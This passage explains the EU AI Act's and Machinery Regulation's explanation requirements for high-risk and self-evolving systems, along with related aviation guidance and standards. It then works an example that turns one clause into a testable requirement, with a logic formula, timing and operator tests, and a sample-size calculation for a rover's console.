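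The right covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. It excludes one category on that list, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* identifies as critical infrastructure. AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a product comes under Annex I instead, so somebody injured by the rover would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, adds that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

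### What rules and standards require

The main transparency rule for high-risk systems is Article 13 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's text, deployers must be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Under Recital 72, which explains the rule's purpose, deployers should also be able to understand how the system works.

Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. Neither requirement sets a standard for what counts as an explanation.

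The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed many of these duties. It also changed how the Act applies to machinery. The European Commission must now write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which already has a clause about explaining planned actions. *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, by the Federation of European Ergonomics Societies, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Machinery Regulation takes effect.

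| Provision | Explainee | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | deployers | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 86 | people affected by certain decisions | 2 August 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation, clause on planned actions | operators | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, AI requirements still to come | not yet settled | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

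Under Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so people may not be able to rely on the right in Article 86 before then.

For aviation, the 2026 amendment requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has already proposed detailed specifications in response to those requirements. EASA (2026) also opened a consultation on a third version of its AI concept paper, which adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning and covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present during a flight, explanations for investigators become more important.

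The first version's contents list separated explainability during operation from explainability for development and after operations, which roughly matches how an operator's needs differ from an engineer's or investigator's. In a September 2026 paper, EASA says that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". This is sensible, but someone still has to decide what level is fit for a particular cockpit.

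The engineering standard IEEE 7001-2021 comes closer to a testable requirement because it sets out measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. ISO/IEC (2025) also organises its explainability guidance, TS 6254, around the people who need explanations. However, none of these laws, standards or aviation documents adopts one of the formal definitions, so an engineer who wants to use one has to translate the official wording into formal terms first.

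### Rewriting one clause

The Machinery Regulation, for example, requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them to its operators in a "comprehensible manner". A rover whose plans are all fixed in advance might not fall under this clause, but its manufacturer could still adopt the requirement. The rewritten requirement below is an illustration, and a real manufacturer would have to base the numbers on a risk assessment.

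| Element | Regulation | Rewritten requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | planned actions | every change of destination |
| Explainee | operators | the trained operator at the rover's console |
| Explanans | "why" | whether the agent believed there was an obstacle on the old route, and whether it believed the radiation there was too high |
| Time limit | none | one second after the change, and before the rover sets off |
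| Pass condition | "comprehensible" | a model check, a timing test and a test with operators |

Assume that the rover stops before changing its destination, that only an obstacle or high radiation can make it do so, and that one step of the model lasts one second. Let O mean that the agent believed in an obstacle at the latest change, and R that it believed the radiation was too high. With K for "the operator knows that" and "next" for "at the following step", the formal part is:

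- always (change → next (stationary ∧ K destination ∧ (K O ∨ K ¬O) ∧ (K R ∨ K ¬R)))

"K destination" means knowing which waypoint the rover has chosen. The last two parts require the operator to know whether each belief was present. A console with a single "route blocked" light would fail, because the operator could not tell whether clearing an obstacle would be enough. A console with separate lights for obstacles and radiation would pass if it also showed the new destination.

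The model check relies on the engineer's description of the console, so the timing test measures the delay on the real rover, with the radio link it will use in the store. The rover fails if the display ever takes longer than a second or if the rover sets off first.

In the last test, each operator sees three recorded changes of destination, one caused by an obstacle, one by radiation and one by both. Each time, the operator has ten seconds to say what would have to change for the rover to use its old route. Operators pass only if they get all three right, so someone guessing among the three possible answers each time has a 1 in 27 chance of passing.

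The manufacturer might want 95% confidence that more than 90% of trained operators would pass. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance that 29 randomly chosen operators would all pass would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. A sample of 29 with no failures is therefore enough. To allow one failure, the manufacturer needs to plan for 46 operators from the start.

The rover could pass all three tests and still mistake shadows for obstacles, because O and R describe only what the agent believed. To cover such mistakes, the manufacturer would need a separate requirement, for example that the console shows the camera image and that operators can spot a false obstacle in it at a specified rate.
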